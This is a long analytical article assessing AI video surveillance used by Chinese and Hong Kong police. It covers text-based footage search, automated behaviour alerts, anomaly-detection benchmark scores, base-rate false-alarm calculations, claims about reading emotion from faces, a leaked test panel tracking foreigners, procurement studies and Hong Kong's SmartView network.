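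Nobody would search that way. To find the man with the broken bicycle, police want three hours of video from 20 cameras. If each camera sees 10,000 people a day, that is 25,000 pictures, and the same calculation gives a 78 percent chance that he is among the first eight results. Restricting the time and place, which officers could always do, improves the search more than several years of progress in the models.

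### No published test of the police products

No independent laboratory appears to have published a test of text search in Hikvision's or Huawei's products. Hikvision says early users finished investigations in seconds, compared with 45 minutes of manual review before. It does not name these users or report how often the search missed the person. The claimed time can hardly include checking the results. At three seconds per picture, checking 100 results would take five minutes, which is still much less than 45.

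The nearest independent test covers face recognition rather than text search. In 2023 IPVM, an American company that tests surveillance equipment, compared systems from eight suppliers, including Hikvision. It varied the camera tilt, the lighting and the direction from which people approached, and some people wore accessories or walked in groups. According to Biometric Update's *IPVM launches evaluation of facial recognition systems in real world conditions*, the systems often fell short of advertised accuracies of 99 percent or more, figures that IPVM traced to idealised or simplified test conditions. The results are a good reason to distrust a manufacturer's figures for text search too.

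In TRECVID, a yearly comparison run by the American standards institute NIST, research teams search the same videos with the same typed queries. *WHU-NERCMS at TRECVID2025* (Duan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Wuhan University team merged the rankings of several models into one list for its 2025 entry. Merging helps only if the models make different mistakes, so a product that relies on a single model probably misses some scenes that another would find. However, TRECVID does not use police footage, and the Wuhan entry was a research system.

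A police force could test a product with its own cameras in a day. It would ask volunteers to walk past the cameras, have bystanders describe them an hour later, search the footage using those descriptions, and count how many volunteers appeared in the first ten results. The test should also include descriptions of people who never walked past, to see what the system returns for them.

### Hats, numbers and darkness

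The way the encoders learn makes some queries predictably hard, such as "a man without a hat". Captions seldom mention what is absent. The wrong captions in a training batch also describe other pictures, such as dogs or kitchens, so the model can usually rule them out by their nouns alone. Training therefore does little to teach it the difference between "with" and "without", and the search may return men in hats. An attribute filter handles this query easily if the software recognised the hat, and Shaanxi's form also includes a value for "uncertain".

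A search for three men with a ladder has a similar problem, because a single vector captures the presence of men and a ladder better than the number of men. If the recorder stores one vector for each detected person, no stored picture shows all three men. The system can also match colours to the wrong objects, so a search for a red coat and a blue bag may find a blue coat and a red bag.

Small objects can disappear when a picture is shrunk for the encoder. CLIP's standard versions take pictures 224 or 336 pixels across. At 224, a 4K frame shrinks 17-fold in width, so a handbag 60 pixels wide ends up less than 4 pixels wide. Cropping each person first avoids most of this loss, but only if the original picture is sharp. On the smallest people that Xuchang's police want software to detect, a hat would be about two pixels high. Ordinary video compression also stores colour at half the resolution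 of brightness, so the "red" in "red hat" might be stored as only one or two colour values.

Footage recorded at night may have no colour. The 250 wireless cameras in Changzhou's contract have infrared lamps that light people up to five metres away, but infrared pictures are black and white, so a red hat looks like any other hat of the same shape. Changzhou's police did require one low-light model to show full colour at night without a lamp. To improve text search, Hikvision recommends 4K cameras and its ColorVu cameras, which record colour in poor light. The lenses and sensors in new cameras can therefore improve the search even if all the analysis runs on a server.

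### What the first result means

The search ranks the pictures it has, so it returns a first result even when the suspect is in none of them. In laboratory tests, every description has a matching picture in the collection, but in an investigation the suspect may have taken a street without one of the selected cameras. If there is an even chance that he passed one, and the search ranks him first in 78 percent of the cases where he did, an officer who treats the first result as the answer will be right 39 percent of the time.

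Setting a minimum similarity score only partly solves the problem. Typical scores vary with the wording, so a threshold that works for "red hat" may hide every correct result for "man with a suitcase". Wrong results can also score high, as with the woman in the scarf, who scored 0.89 without wearing a hat.

The more serious risk comes when an officer follows a text search with a picture search, a combination Hikvision recommends. A typed query finds, for example, a white car, and a second tool finds the same car on other cameras and arranges its appearances on a timeline. Police can do much the same with faces. The Shanghai Public Security Bureau requires its system to rank the correct file first more than 99.9 percent of the time, out of about 100 million files, and to search up to a year of sightings. If an officer starts with the wrong woman in a red hat, this system will very probably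 identify her correctly. The officer will then have the name, face and up to a year of movements of someone whose only connection with the case is that she matched the description.

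## Alerts for abnormal behaviour

Unlike a text search, which an officer runs after hearing about an event, a behaviour alert has to detect the event automatically, on cameras that film ordinary life nearly all the time. Olcott lists four alerts, for erratic driving, crowds, unauthorised entry and lingering by bridges. Software can produce them using rules that an operator sets by hand or a model trained on video.

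### Rules on tracked objects

A hand-set rule works on the tracks of people and vehicles. For unauthorised entry, an operator draws a line on the picture from point *A* to point *B*. The software takes the point *P* where a person's feet touch the ground and computes

$$c=(x_B-x_A)(y_P-y_A)-(y_B-y_A)(x_P-x_A)$$

This number is positive on one side of the line and negative on the other. If its sign changes while the person is between *A* and *B*, the camera sends an alert.

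The other rules are just as simple. The software detects lingering by timing how long each track stays inside a marked area, and detects a crowd by counting the tracks there. It detects erratic driving by comparing a vehicle's direction and speed with those normal for the lane.

| Alert | Rule | Harmless scene that also triggers it | Visible clue that a model might use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised entry | A person crosses a line | A gardener working inside the fence | Work clothes and tools |
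| Crowd | The head count passes a limit | A queue for a bus | People standing in line |
| Lingering by a bridge | A person stays beyond a time limit | Someone fishing | The rod, or a leg over the railing |
| Erratic driving | A vehicle swerves or stops | A driver avoiding a fallen box | The box |

These calculations need almost no computing power once the camera has the tracks. Most of the difficulty is in tracking people accurately. If a lorry hides the person on the bridge for a few seconds, the software may start a new track and reset the timer. In a dense crowd, where the count matters most, people overlap and the software counts too few.

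Police could buy many of these functions before multimodal models arrived, and Changzhou's police did so in 2022. In its sales brochure, Hikvision dates its first video analysis to 2006. That software detected objects without classifying them, so leaves and headlights could set off an alarm. A second generation in 2016 could tell people and vehicles from other objects, and large models followed in 2024.

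### Models that judge a scene

A model can also learn what a place normally looks like and flag whatever differs. Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, tested a simple version that turns each frame into a feature vector *v* and finds the five most similar vectors from normal footage, *n*₁ to *n*₅. The anomaly score is

$$a=1-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\cos(v,n_k)$$

If the similarities average 0.97 on an ordinary morning, the score is 0.03. A van on the footpath might lower the average to 0.80 and raise the score to 0.20. Nobody has to list vans in advance, but as Rashidi points out, rare events are not necessarily threats, and the van would get the same score whether it was there for a delivery or an attack.

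Other models learn from examples of abnormal behaviour. Marking the exact start and end of every fight is slow, so researchers usually label only whole videos as normal or abnormal. The training software divides each video into clips, scores each clip for abnormality and commonly uses the highest score as the video's score. It then adjusts the model to raise this score for abnormal videos and lower it for normal ones. The model gradually learns to identify the abnormal clips, but it can also learn to rely on the scenery. If most of the fights happen in car parks, it may give an empty car park a high score. Chen, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Evidence Selection for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*, attribute much of the instability of existing detectors to this reliance on scenery.

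Multimodal models can judge a clip against a written description without any training on labelled surveillance video. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Hazard Resemblance*, wrote descriptions of eight types of hazard and paired each with harmless scenes that look similar. For vehicles, the hazard is an impact or loss of control, and the harmless counterpart includes controlled braking and parking. The system divides video into two-second intervals and gives the model two frames from each interval, with two from before and two from after. It then compares the model's internal scores for the words "abnormal" and "normal", *z*ₐ and *z*ₙ:

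$$p=\frac{e^{z_a}}{e^{z_a}+e^{z_n}}$$

The result *p* is the probability that the interval is abnormal. The harmless descriptions help the model separate abnormal intervals from normal ones. When the researchers asked the same model only whether intervals were abnormal, the median probability was 58 percent for abnormal intervals and 26 percent for normal ones. With the paired descriptions, the medians were 69 and 17 percent.

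This approach would let Xuchang's police write alerts in ordinary language, as they want to, but it needs much more computing power than alerts based on a timer or a line. Yin and colleagues used a model with 8 billion parameters, which is far too large for ordinary camera chips. Judging each of Xuchang's 200 live streams once every two seconds would require 100 judgements a second.

*Cerberus* (2025) reports that such models detect abnormal events much better than CLIP but require too much computation for real-time use unless a lighter filter screens the video first. Smaller models may reduce this problem. Borodin, Kondrashov and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarking Compact VLMs for Clip-Level Surveillance Anomaly Detection Under Weak Supervision* that compact multimodal models matched established detectors after some additional training, at a competitive speed.

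### Scores on standard videos

Researchers usually report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen abnormal frame higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 50 percent and perfect ranking gives 100 percent.

UCF-Crime is the best-known collection of real surveillance video. It has 128 hours of footage covering 13 types of event, according to *Enhancing Weakly Supervised Multimodal Video Anomaly Detection through Text Guidance* (2026). The table shows the highest scores in the comparisons by Yin and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues.

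| Dataset | Content | Videos | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-Crime | Surveillance footage of arson, fighting and other events | 1,900 | 88.96% AUC |
| XD-Violence | Violence in surveillance footage, online videos and films | 4,754 | 87.68% average precision |
| ShanghaiTech | A campus, filmed in 13 scenes | 437 | 97.99% AUC |
| UBnormal | Computer-generated scenes | 543 | 77.55% AUC |

Progress on UCF-Crime has been slow compared with text search. A 2018 method scored 81.84 percent, and the best score since, from a 2025 multimodal model trained for this task, is only seven points higher. Chen and colleagues' detector reached 88.46 percent in 2026. The system with paired descriptions scored 86.15 percent that year without such training, compared with 80.60 percent when the researchers asked its model directly.

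A detector with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms. Average precision is stricter because it measures the share of flagged frames that are actually abnormal, averaged over different thresholds. On UCF-Crime, Chen and colleagues' detector has an AUC of 88.46 percent but an average precision of only 31.21 percent.

Abnormal events are far more common even in that test than on a street. Of its 290 videos, 140 contain an abnormal event, according to *Context-structured Video Anomaly Detection with Large Vision-Language Models* (2026). Yin and colleagues divided the videos into two-second intervals and excluded those that mixed normal and abnormal footage. About 7 percent of the rest were abnormal.

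Benschop, Meo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video*, ran a test closer to a practical alert. The team, which included a researcher from a Dutch police laboratory, asked four small multimodal models to separate fights from harmless scenes. The models were right 82 to 86 percent of the time but wrongly flagged 8.5 to 24.5 percent of the harmless videos. Blurring the faces raised this range to 10.5 to 33.5 percent, a bad sign for cameras mounted too high to capture clear faces. Adding example pictures to the instructions improved accuracy on average but tended to cause more false alarms. The team concluded that the models showed promise for simple tasks such as finding fights but were not reliable enough for autonomous surveillance.

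### When the scene changes

Police need alerts from cameras whose footage was not in the training data. Chen and colleagues trained their detector on the ShanghaiTech campus videos and tested it on UCF-Crime, where its AUC fell from 88.46 to 56.12 percent. When they trained it on UCF-Crime and tested it on ShanghaiTech, its AUC fell from 97.99 to 55.90 percent. It still did better than the six other detectors they compared, several of which scored below 50 percent.

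Rashidi found the same problem with detectors that learn only from normal footage. Across four collections, the average AUC was 70.4 percent when training and test footage came from the same collection and 49.9 percent, no better than guessing, when they came from different ones. The image model that scored best on footage from its own training collection had the largest drop in score.

Rashidi also reports a median of 31,931 false alarms an hour, counting each wrongly flagged frame as one alarm. At ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, the detector was flagging almost nine in ten frames because Rashidi had set the threshold low enough to catch 90 percent of the abnormal ones. The detector was useless at that setting, but police would not receive 31,931 messages an hour, because a real system would merge consecutive flagged frames into one alert.

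These results probably overstate the problem for better designs. Rashidi deliberately used simple detectors, and changing the collection also changes what counts as "abnormal". For example, cycling is abnormal on a campus footpath but ordinary on most Chinese streets.

Detectors that analyse only body movement lose less performance when tested on a collection they weren't trained on. *VQ-VAD* (2026) describes one whose AUC on ShanghaiTech was 80.55 percent after training on that collection and 75.09 percent after training only on normal movements from another. On a harder collection, its AUC was low even after training on the same collection, at 65.33 percent, and fell to 57.40 percent after training on another.

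Multimodal models have their clearest advantage here. The system with paired descriptions scored 86.15 percent on UCF-Crime without training on it. It is therefore fairer to compare it with Chen and colleagues' transferred detector, which scored 56.12 percent, than with the detector trained on UCF-Crime, which scored 88.46 percent. A police force could install such a system without first collecting examples of abnormal behaviour from every street. Someone would still have to write suitable descriptions, and the eight that worked on these videos may not work in a railway station at New Year.

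### What Hikvision promises

Hikvision's advertised 90 percent cut in false alarms is for perimeter protection, the simplest of these tasks. Hikvision's *DeepinView Camera* puts the cut at "up to" 90 percent in laboratory tests, but its *DeepinViewX Cameras with a Large Vision Model* puts it at "over 90%" and refers to "real-world testing".

According to the second product page, the comparison is between cameras with the same detection rate. If that is true, the cut did not come from missing more intruders.

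In an earlier brochure, Hikvision claimed a cut of about 80 percent compared with its previous AI cameras. It also offered to put the large model in a recorder connected to existing cameras, where the model could reanalyse their alarms.

No independent laboratory appears to have published a test of Hikvision's or Huawei's behaviour alerts. In *perimeter protection*, Hikvision lists inconsistent accuracy across scenes as a weakness of video alarms and presents its large models as the solution. Average accuracy at the company's own test sites may therefore be a poor predictor of accuracy at any particular fence.

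### Why most alerts can be false

Even a very low error rate produces many false alarms when software checks millions of harmless cases. The Shanghai Public Security Bureau sets a 0.01 percent error limit for face alerts. If that limit applied to all 80 million of its daily face records, and almost none of them showed a listed person, the system could raise 8,000 false alerts a day, or one every 11 seconds. The limit and the volume come from requirements for two different modules, so this calculation illustrates the scale but does not forecast Shanghai's alerts.

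Behaviour is harder to recognise than a face, and the events are rare. The share of alerts that are real is

$$R=\frac{pd}{pd+(1-p)f}$$

where *p* is the share of cases in which the event occurs, *d* is the share of events that the system detects and *f* is its false alarm rate.

Suppose a city runs a fight alert on 1,000 cameras and counts each minute from each camera as one case. That makes 1.44 million cases a day. Assume that ten of them contain a fight and the system detects nine. Both numbers are invented for the example.

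Li and Xiao (2026) report a favourable laboratory false alarm rate in *Adaptive Multi-Granularity Temporal Modeling for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*. Their detector wrongly flagged 0.54 percent of frames in UCF-Crime's normal videos, about half the rate of an earlier method in their comparison. At that rate, the example would produce 7,776 false alerts and nine real ones, so only one alert in 865 would be real.

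| Assumed false alarm rate | Basis | False alerts a day | Real alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | Best rate in the fight test by Benschop and colleagues | About 122,400 | 1 in 13,600 |
| 0.54% | Li and Xiao's laboratory result | 7,776 | 1 in 865 |
| 0.054% | The same result with a 90 percent cut | 778 | 1 in 87 |
| 0.000625% | Rate needed for half the alerts to be real | 9 | 1 in 2 |

To reach the last row, each camera could raise only one false alarm every 111 days.

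The rates in the first three rows come from tests on frames or whole videos, so applying them to minutes is another assumption. The true number of false alarms could be higher, because any of the many frames in a minute could trigger one. But false alarms often come in clusters from one cause, such as children playing, and software can merge them.

Police can improve the odds that an alert is genuine by choosing where to use it. At a closed military site at night, nearly anyone inside the fence has entered without authorisation, so the software only has to recognise a person. On a busy pavement, it also has to distinguish abnormal behaviour from normal behaviour.

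A second check also works well. If a larger model reviewed the 7,785 alerts in the example, rejected 99 percent of the false ones and kept 95 percent of the real ones, about one in ten of the remaining alerts would be real. The larger model would examine only about half a percent of the day's minutes. The gain would be smaller if both models made the same mistakes.

Whether one real alert in 865 is acceptable depends on what happens after each alert. If an operator needs ten seconds to look at each one, 7,785 alerts take 21.6 hours, or nearly three eight-hour shifts. That may be worthwhile for alerts about people at risk of suicide, since nobody could watch 1,000 screens instead. But an operator who has dismissed several hundred harmless scenes may dismiss the real one too. And if officers stop and question the person in each alert, they will stop thousands of people who did nothing wrong.

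### Recognising an act and predicting one

Anyone can check an alert for a fight against the video, but not an alert about someone's intentions, because the camera can't film those. When a person lingers by a bridge, the software detects that they have stayed there, and somebody then infers why.

Better cameras can improve only the detection of behaviour, not the inference of intent. If 2,000 people in a month stayed at a bridge railing for more than ten minutes and two of them intended to jump, a system that detected lingering perfectly would still be right about suicidal intent in only 0.1 percent of its alerts. A multimodal model could raise that share by using other visible signs, such as a person climbing over the railing, but by then the attempt has begun and officers have very little time.

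The laboratory scores do not measure how well a model predicts events. Researchers mark the start and end of each event, and a detector that reacts before the start loses points. In one example, Chen and colleagues' detector responded slightly early to what may have been a precursor of the event, which counted as an error. Such early signs could be useful to police, but a test of prediction would also have to count the times when the same signs led to nothing, which these datasets do not record.

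Some police equipment already acts on such judgements. *How to catch a baddie* (Tay, 2026) describes a robot dog at a September 2026 police exhibition in Jiangsu that fires a net at a person who raises a knife. Its maker, Nexwise, has sold the dog and similar devices to 30 Chinese cities. The dog can respond on its own to more than 200 situations, including "suspicious or hostile behaviour". A raised knife is visible, though the person holding it may be a cook or an actor. Judging behaviour "suspicious" is less certain because it depends on a guess about what someone will do. When the dog acts on its own, no operator can dismiss a false alarm first.

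### Reading stress and motives from a face

Companies at a police equipment fair in Beijing in June 2026 also offered to assess a suspect's mental state. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) describes a camera from Tiandy, a surveillance company in Tianjin. Tiandy says the camera can measure heart rate, blood pressure, blood oxygen and blood flow in up to six people after about ten seconds, with more than 90 percent accuracy. The company recommends it for waiting areas outside interrogation rooms.

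A camera can pick up a person's pulse if they keep still in good light, because each heartbeat slightly changes the amount of blood in the skin and therefore its colour. Blood pressure is much harder to infer from these colour changes. The "90 percent accurate" claim means little unless Tiandy says how large an error it accepts for each measurement.

Even an accurate pulse reading wouldn't be enough to tell why a suspect's heart is racing, which may be because of guilt, fear of the police, illness or climbing stairs. Tiandy's examples include warning of a medical emergency, where the cause matters less at first.

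Lianxin Technology makes much bolder claims. According to The Star, the company says its cameras and language model can assess a person's personality, emotional stability, "core motivations" and risk of committing a crime from eight to 12 seconds of footage of their face. Lianxin also says that more than 30 police stations use the system and that it is based on 80 million human samples.

Research on facial expressions gives little support for this. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. But people express the same emotion in very different ways, depending on culture and situation, and one facial movement can accompany several emotions. Software can therefore recognise a scowl, much as Changzhou's cameras assign an expression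 to each face, without identifying whether the person is angry, concentrating or looking into the sun.

Motives and future crimes are less directly linked to the face than a passing emotion is. To test a crime-risk score, researchers would have to score a large group, follow its members for years and compare the predictions with what the members did. Lianxin's 80 million samples would help only if they included those outcomes, and the company has not said that they do. Its registration with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, does not replace such a test.

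Such products predate the latest models. The Star's *AI-enabled ‘covert’ detention monitoring cameras, drone disrupters headline China police gear fair* (2024) describes a company that claimed to judge detainees' moods from more than 20 facial expressions. Neither Hikvision nor Huawei made any of these claims. The equipment is mostly for people held in front of a camera, who are far easier to film than passers-by are from a pole-mounted camera.

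The products are in use despite weak evidence that they work. Anhui Wuyu Security Technology says it can assess emotion, character and integrity from faces and voices. It reports that its customers, in more than 20 provinces and cities, include border inspection stations and kindergartens that screen job applicants. Lianxin suggests that police use its risk assessment when deciding whether to detain a suspect. If police detain people with high scores, they cannot find out which of them would have stayed out of trouble, so they lose much of the evidence that could prove the scores wrong.

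## Records of camera systems in use

The figures that police and local newspapers have published in Hangzhou mostly concern AI tools other than the new equipment, and the closest to a camera result comes from Hikvision's rival Dahua. Hangzhou should be one of the easiest places to check whether the equipment helps police, because Hikvision is based there and the industry executives who told Olcott that the equipment "saves a lot of time" were talking about forces such as Hangzhou's.

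### What Hangzhou has published

The police do measure how well some of their AI tools perform. Zhejiang Daily's *科技来助力 协同聚合力* (2026), on a September meeting of the province's police chiefs, reports that an AI agent answers more than 77.4 percent of Hangzhou's emergency calls and that the time to fill in a form and dispatch officers has fallen by an average of one minute. In Lishui, also in Zhejiang, a tool for tracing scam withdrawals has cut the time to analyze a lead from more than two hours to under three minutes.

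Neither result involves searching video. A police force that can time its dispatchers to the minute could also time footage searches before and after an upgrade. The police may consider that figure sensitive, or perhaps nobody has measured it.

Hangzhou Net's *不只是拍下来，还能看懂！* (2026) describes a Dahua device with several lenses and a large vision model, which counts people and vehicles, tracks abnormal events and covers as much ground as six to eight ordinary cameras. A Dahua product manager says it is in use on Hubin pedestrian street and at concert venues, and that it can raise *tongxing* speed by 30 percent. The word as printed makes little sense in the sentence and is probably a misprint for a similar-sounding word meaning "passage", in which case the manager meant how fast crowds move, not how fast police respond.

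In a demonstration by the seller, the reporter also watched Dahua's picture-search tool find a target in a private business park in less than a minute, without using a number plate. The article's examples of Hikvision's work are machines that test coal and inspect welds.

Crime totals are even harder to connect to cameras. Hangzhou's police received 16.45 percent fewer reports of crime and 10.06 percent fewer reports of public-order offences over the National Day holiday in October 2026 than a year earlier, according to Zhejiang Online's *“大青鱼”潜入西湖、机器狗巡逻高铁站* (2026). The force filled 133,000 security shifts and also used drones, robot dogs and a robotic fish in West Lake. The article does not attribute the fall to cameras. The 2025 holiday lasted eight days, one day longer than in 2026, because it overlapped with the Mid-Autumn Festival. If the police compared whole holidays, the shorter holiday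 alone could account for a drop of about an eighth.

### Lost children and hidden boats

Police also publicise individual successes, especially searches for missing children. On 1 October 2025 a visitor to a park beside West Lake reported a lost daughter. Officers studied public video to decide where to look, and a drone found the girl after 12 minutes. The whole search took 26 minutes, according to Huanqiu's *西湖景区AI警队立功了!26分钟寻回走失女童* (2025), which relies on the local police's account.

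Shenzhen's police report an even faster search in August 2026, when a four-year-old girl wandered off while her parents napped. Officers used video and other data to help find her within 10 minutes of the call. Legal Daily's *深圳公安创新机制筑牢民生安全防线* (2026), which reports the case, also describes a missing-persons centre staffed around the clock. The centre starts every search immediately, however long the person has been missing, and can call on traffic police, railway police and neighbourhood volunteers. Good organisation may explain as much of the speed as the cameras do.

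These cases are good evidence that officers use video in urgent searches, but they provide little evidence of an upgrade's effect, because neither account identifies the cameras or software, or gives an average search time that includes failed searches.

Police in Zhoushan, an island city near Hangzhou, have an AI system for the coast. China News Service's *浙江舟山公安海防领域智能体* (2026) says it recognises concealed illegal vessels with more than 98 percent accuracy. This figure has a similar weakness. If one boat in 1,000 is illegal and the system judges both legal and illegal boats correctly 98 percent of the time, only about one alert in 21 would be for an illegal boat.

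The executives' remark about saving time is still plausible, because Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, describes the existing system as costly and dependent on a great deal of human effort. Weber argues that the Communist Party wants AI to do most of this work. It is not known how much time Hangzhou's police have saved.

### The Zhangjiakou test panel

The most detailed view of how police software handles camera records comes from an unprotected web panel that a researcher found early in 2026. Developers had made it to track foreigners for the police of Zhangjiakou, a skiing centre in Hebei province that co-hosted the 2022 Winter Olympics. The researcher, a former journalist in China, published the findings in *Sharp Eyes* under the pseudonym NetAskari.

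NetAskari calls the panel a test system. It had no connection to live data, some functions were only outlined, and it became less stable over three months of observation, apparently because nobody was maintaining it. Every person on it had the same "risk level" of 63 percent, almost certainly a placeholder. The panel is therefore not evidence that Zhangjiakou's police can score foreigners for risk.

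Many of the personal records were real, however. The panel had entries for nearly 12,000 people, according to a *New York Times* article excerpted in OODA Loop's *How China keeps tabs on foreigners*. They included more than 700 foreign residents of the city and more than 300 foreign journalists, some of whom had never been there. The journalists' files contained passport numbers, private phone numbers and photographs that NetAskari recognised as the kind officials take during visa applications in Beijing. Zheng (2026), in *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide*, reports that the records included NetAskari's own details. A developer would probably have needed help from someone with access to government records to assemble such files.

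The panel listed how often cameras had captured a person, along with hotel stays, hospital visits and train journeys, including the carriage and seat. It also used photographs from the face recognition gates at ski lifts. Other fields covered petrol purchases, where the person shopped, and visits to areas where people petition the authorities. NetAskari suspects the police want petrol records because they fear protesters may set themselves on fire.

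To combine such records, software has to link each one to a person. A train ticket or hotel registration already includes a passport number, while a camera capture needs a face match first. Each record then has a person, a place and a time, so sorting one person's records by time produces a route, which might run from a seat on the morning train from Beijing to a hotel desk, a street camera and a ski lift. Each extra source fills gaps in the others, since a hotel registration records a guest's location even if no camera captured their face clearly.

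The panel could also draw a network of acquaintances based on how often cameras caught people together. Among 700 residents there are 244,650 possible pairs, so even a low error rate could produce many false links. Two strangers who ski at the same resort every Saturday, for example, may look like friends. NetAskari found nothing that shows how well the system separated such coincidences from real contacts.

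Zheng makes the stronger claim that authorities can "perfectly anticipate your itinerary" and no longer need to follow reporters by car. A disconnected demonstration cannot prove either point. But similar products are on the market, and Zheng reports that police in Shanghai's Putuo district awarded a $200,000 contract for a "Holistic Personnel Archive System" in 2025.

The system that NetAskari describes uses ordinary face recognition to record sightings, and it is powerful because it joins them to records that other organisations already hold. None of the functions described needs text search, a behaviour alert or a large model in a camera. Newer cameras could provide clearer images of faces and more sightings, but for someone whose passport photograph the police have, access to railway and hotel databases may add more to the file than a better camera would.

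### Procurement in four border and minority regions

The largest recent study of surveillance purchases is *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), produced by C4ADS, a Washington research organisation that studies security threats through public records. It uses government and company records from Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. The study partly fills a gap left by ChinaFile, which could collect few procurement notices from Xinjiang in 2020.

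Kondi found the documents by searching for terms that officials commonly use. In *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*, Tatlow and Feng (2026) list some of these terms, including "11 types and 59 kinds of key persons" and "Identification of Non-Han Persons Including an Independent Alarm". The table shows their record counts and a rough yearly average that I added.

| Authority | Records | Period | Average a year |
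|---|---|---|---|
| Inner Mongolia | 165,940 | December 2013 to January 2026 | 13,600 |
| Xinjiang | 112,077 | September 2020 to April 2025 | 24,000 |
| Tibet | 41,729 | July 2019 to June 2025 | 7,000 |
| Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps | 21,572 | June 2022 to April 2025 | 7,400 |
| Hong Kong | 5,880 | December 2019 to April 2025 | 1,100 |

The Production and Construction Corps is a paramilitary organisation that also runs businesses and governs cities in Xinjiang. Tatlow and Feng give a total of 346,298 records, but their regional figures add up to 347,198, a difference too small to matter.

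Inner Mongolia has the most records because its collection goes back to 2013, but Xinjiang has a much higher yearly average. These averages measure numbers of documents, not cameras or contracts, and some governments publish more of their purchases than others do.

Searching by official terms also affects which documents are in the sample. The search will find a notice that refers to "key persons" but may miss one for "video equipment" that serves the same purpose. It would also miss documents like Shanghai's, in which police replaced such terms with initials. The collection identifies the buyers and suppliers in the contracts it contains, but it cannot provide a reliable market share for any manufacturer.

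Kondi found that police bureaus are the main buyers and are acquiring biometric technology that uses AI. The suppliers are mostly Chinese distributors, especially the three largest telecommunications companies. Hikvision and Uniview remain major manufacturers of the equipment despite American sanctions. These findings draw on a much larger set of documents from different regions and support Olcott's report that distributors, not Hikvision itself, bid for police contracts.

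The study's executive summary names Hikvision and Uniview as examples of sanctioned manufacturers but does not mention Huawei. This omission is not evidence that Huawei sells little to these police forces, since a contract with a telecommunications company may not list the maker of every component.

The study provides little information about the 2026 upgrade because only its Inner Mongolia records continue into 2026. Its records for Xinjiang and Hong Kong end in April 2025, a month after Hikvision began selling text search. The term "AI-enabled biometric technology" could also mean the face recognition that police had been buying for a decade.

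*Hardwired Repression* (2026), an earlier study by C4ADS, cites purchase documents connected with vocational schools in Xinjiang, which critics describe as places of indoctrination and detention. The documents specify chips below the threshold for American controls on AI processors, so the buyers could get what they wanted without smuggling the best chips. These documents and Beihai's expansion, which used cards comparable to a 2018 model, suggest that much surveillance runs on modest hardware.

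### SmartView in Hong Kong

Hong Kong is a useful comparison because its police have publicly explained when officers may use face recognition. The police launched the SmartView camera network in 2024 and switched on face recognition on 16 November 2026. CNA's *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network* (2026) reports that AI will also monitor crowds and read number plates.

The size of the network is uncertain. Zhao's article in the state-run *Global Times*, *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security* (2026), reports more than 10,000 cameras and a target of 60,000 by 2028. Two days earlier, Noovo Info published an Agence France-Presse story, *Hong Kong active la reconnaissance faciale par IA sur son réseau* (2026), that counted just over 5,000 cameras installed since 2024. SmartView also takes video from other organisations'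 cameras, which the higher figure may include.

*Facial recognition and mall cameras in Hong Kong's SmartView programme* (anoni.net community, 2026) gives the fullest account of the rules, comparing local news reports of a police briefing on 5 November. Officers can use SmartView to search selected recordings for a suspect's face or to get an alert when a particular person, such as a missing pensioner, passes a camera. An officer of at least inspector rank must approve each use.

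The police told Zhao that only a few trained officers have access, that the system logs every operation for later review, and that a person checks each result before anyone acts on it. The system deletes most footage within 31 days and face recognition data within 180 days. Police may keep footage longer if they consider it in the public interest.

Unlike police using the mainland systems, Hong Kong police are supposed to have a particular case before they start a search. Shanghai's police, for example, plan to check passing faces against their watch lists continuously. Outsiders can't check whether Hong Kong police follow their rule, because the police keep and review the logs themselves.

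The 180-day rule is also ambiguous. Some reports describe the stored data as the times and places of a person's appearances, while another includes pictures of faces. The system may store this data only for people whom an inspector has approved as targets, which would affect few residents, or it may compute a feature vector for everyone who passes and let officers search the vectors later, which would affect nearly all of them. The police argue that the data takes up little space and can help with crimes six months old, which fits the second reading better, but their remarks about limited computing power fit the first.

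A police superintendent said the force does not have the computing resources to run face recognition on every camera, so it will run it on selected cameras, around the clock if necessary. Xuchang's police share their servers in much the same way. Even a rich city with a new network lacked the computing power at the start to analyze every stream continuously, which supports the practical case for putting the chips in the cameras.

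SmartView also has better published results than any mainland system. Police say it had helped them solve 2,192 criminal cases and make 2,831 arrests by 31 October 2026. They have not defined "helped", so the total may include cases in which the video only confirmed a witness's account. Almost all of these results must have come from ordinary footage and other software, because the police did not switch on face recognition until two weeks later. They had used it in an October trial, however, to find a missing person in their eighties within 90 minutes of the report.

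None of these accounts identifies who supplied the cameras or face recognition software, so SmartView isn't evidence about Hikvision or Huawei. C4ADS did find a foreign supplier of other biometric equipment. Tatlow and Feng report that a subsidiary of the French company Thales received more than $10 million in 2021 and 2023 for systems that identify people in Hong Kong by their fingerprints and palm prints.

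### Protest after the cameras arrive

Police success stories don't show what would have happened without the cameras. The economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues tried to answer this question for protests in *AI-tocracy* (2023) by comparing different parts of China over time. They took 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events drawn from news reports. They also examined nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

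The study tests whether unrest leads to purchases, and whether purchases then reduce unrest. In simplified form, the two relationships are

$$A_{i,t+1}=\alpha\,U_{i,t}+\text{other factors}$$

$$U_{i,t+1}=\beta\,A_{i,t}+\text{other factors}$$

where *U* is the amount of unrest in place *i* during period *t*, and *A* is the amount of face recognition technology that the authorities buy. Beraja and colleagues found that α is positive and β is negative. Local governments bought more face recognition after protests, and places that had bought more then had less unrest.

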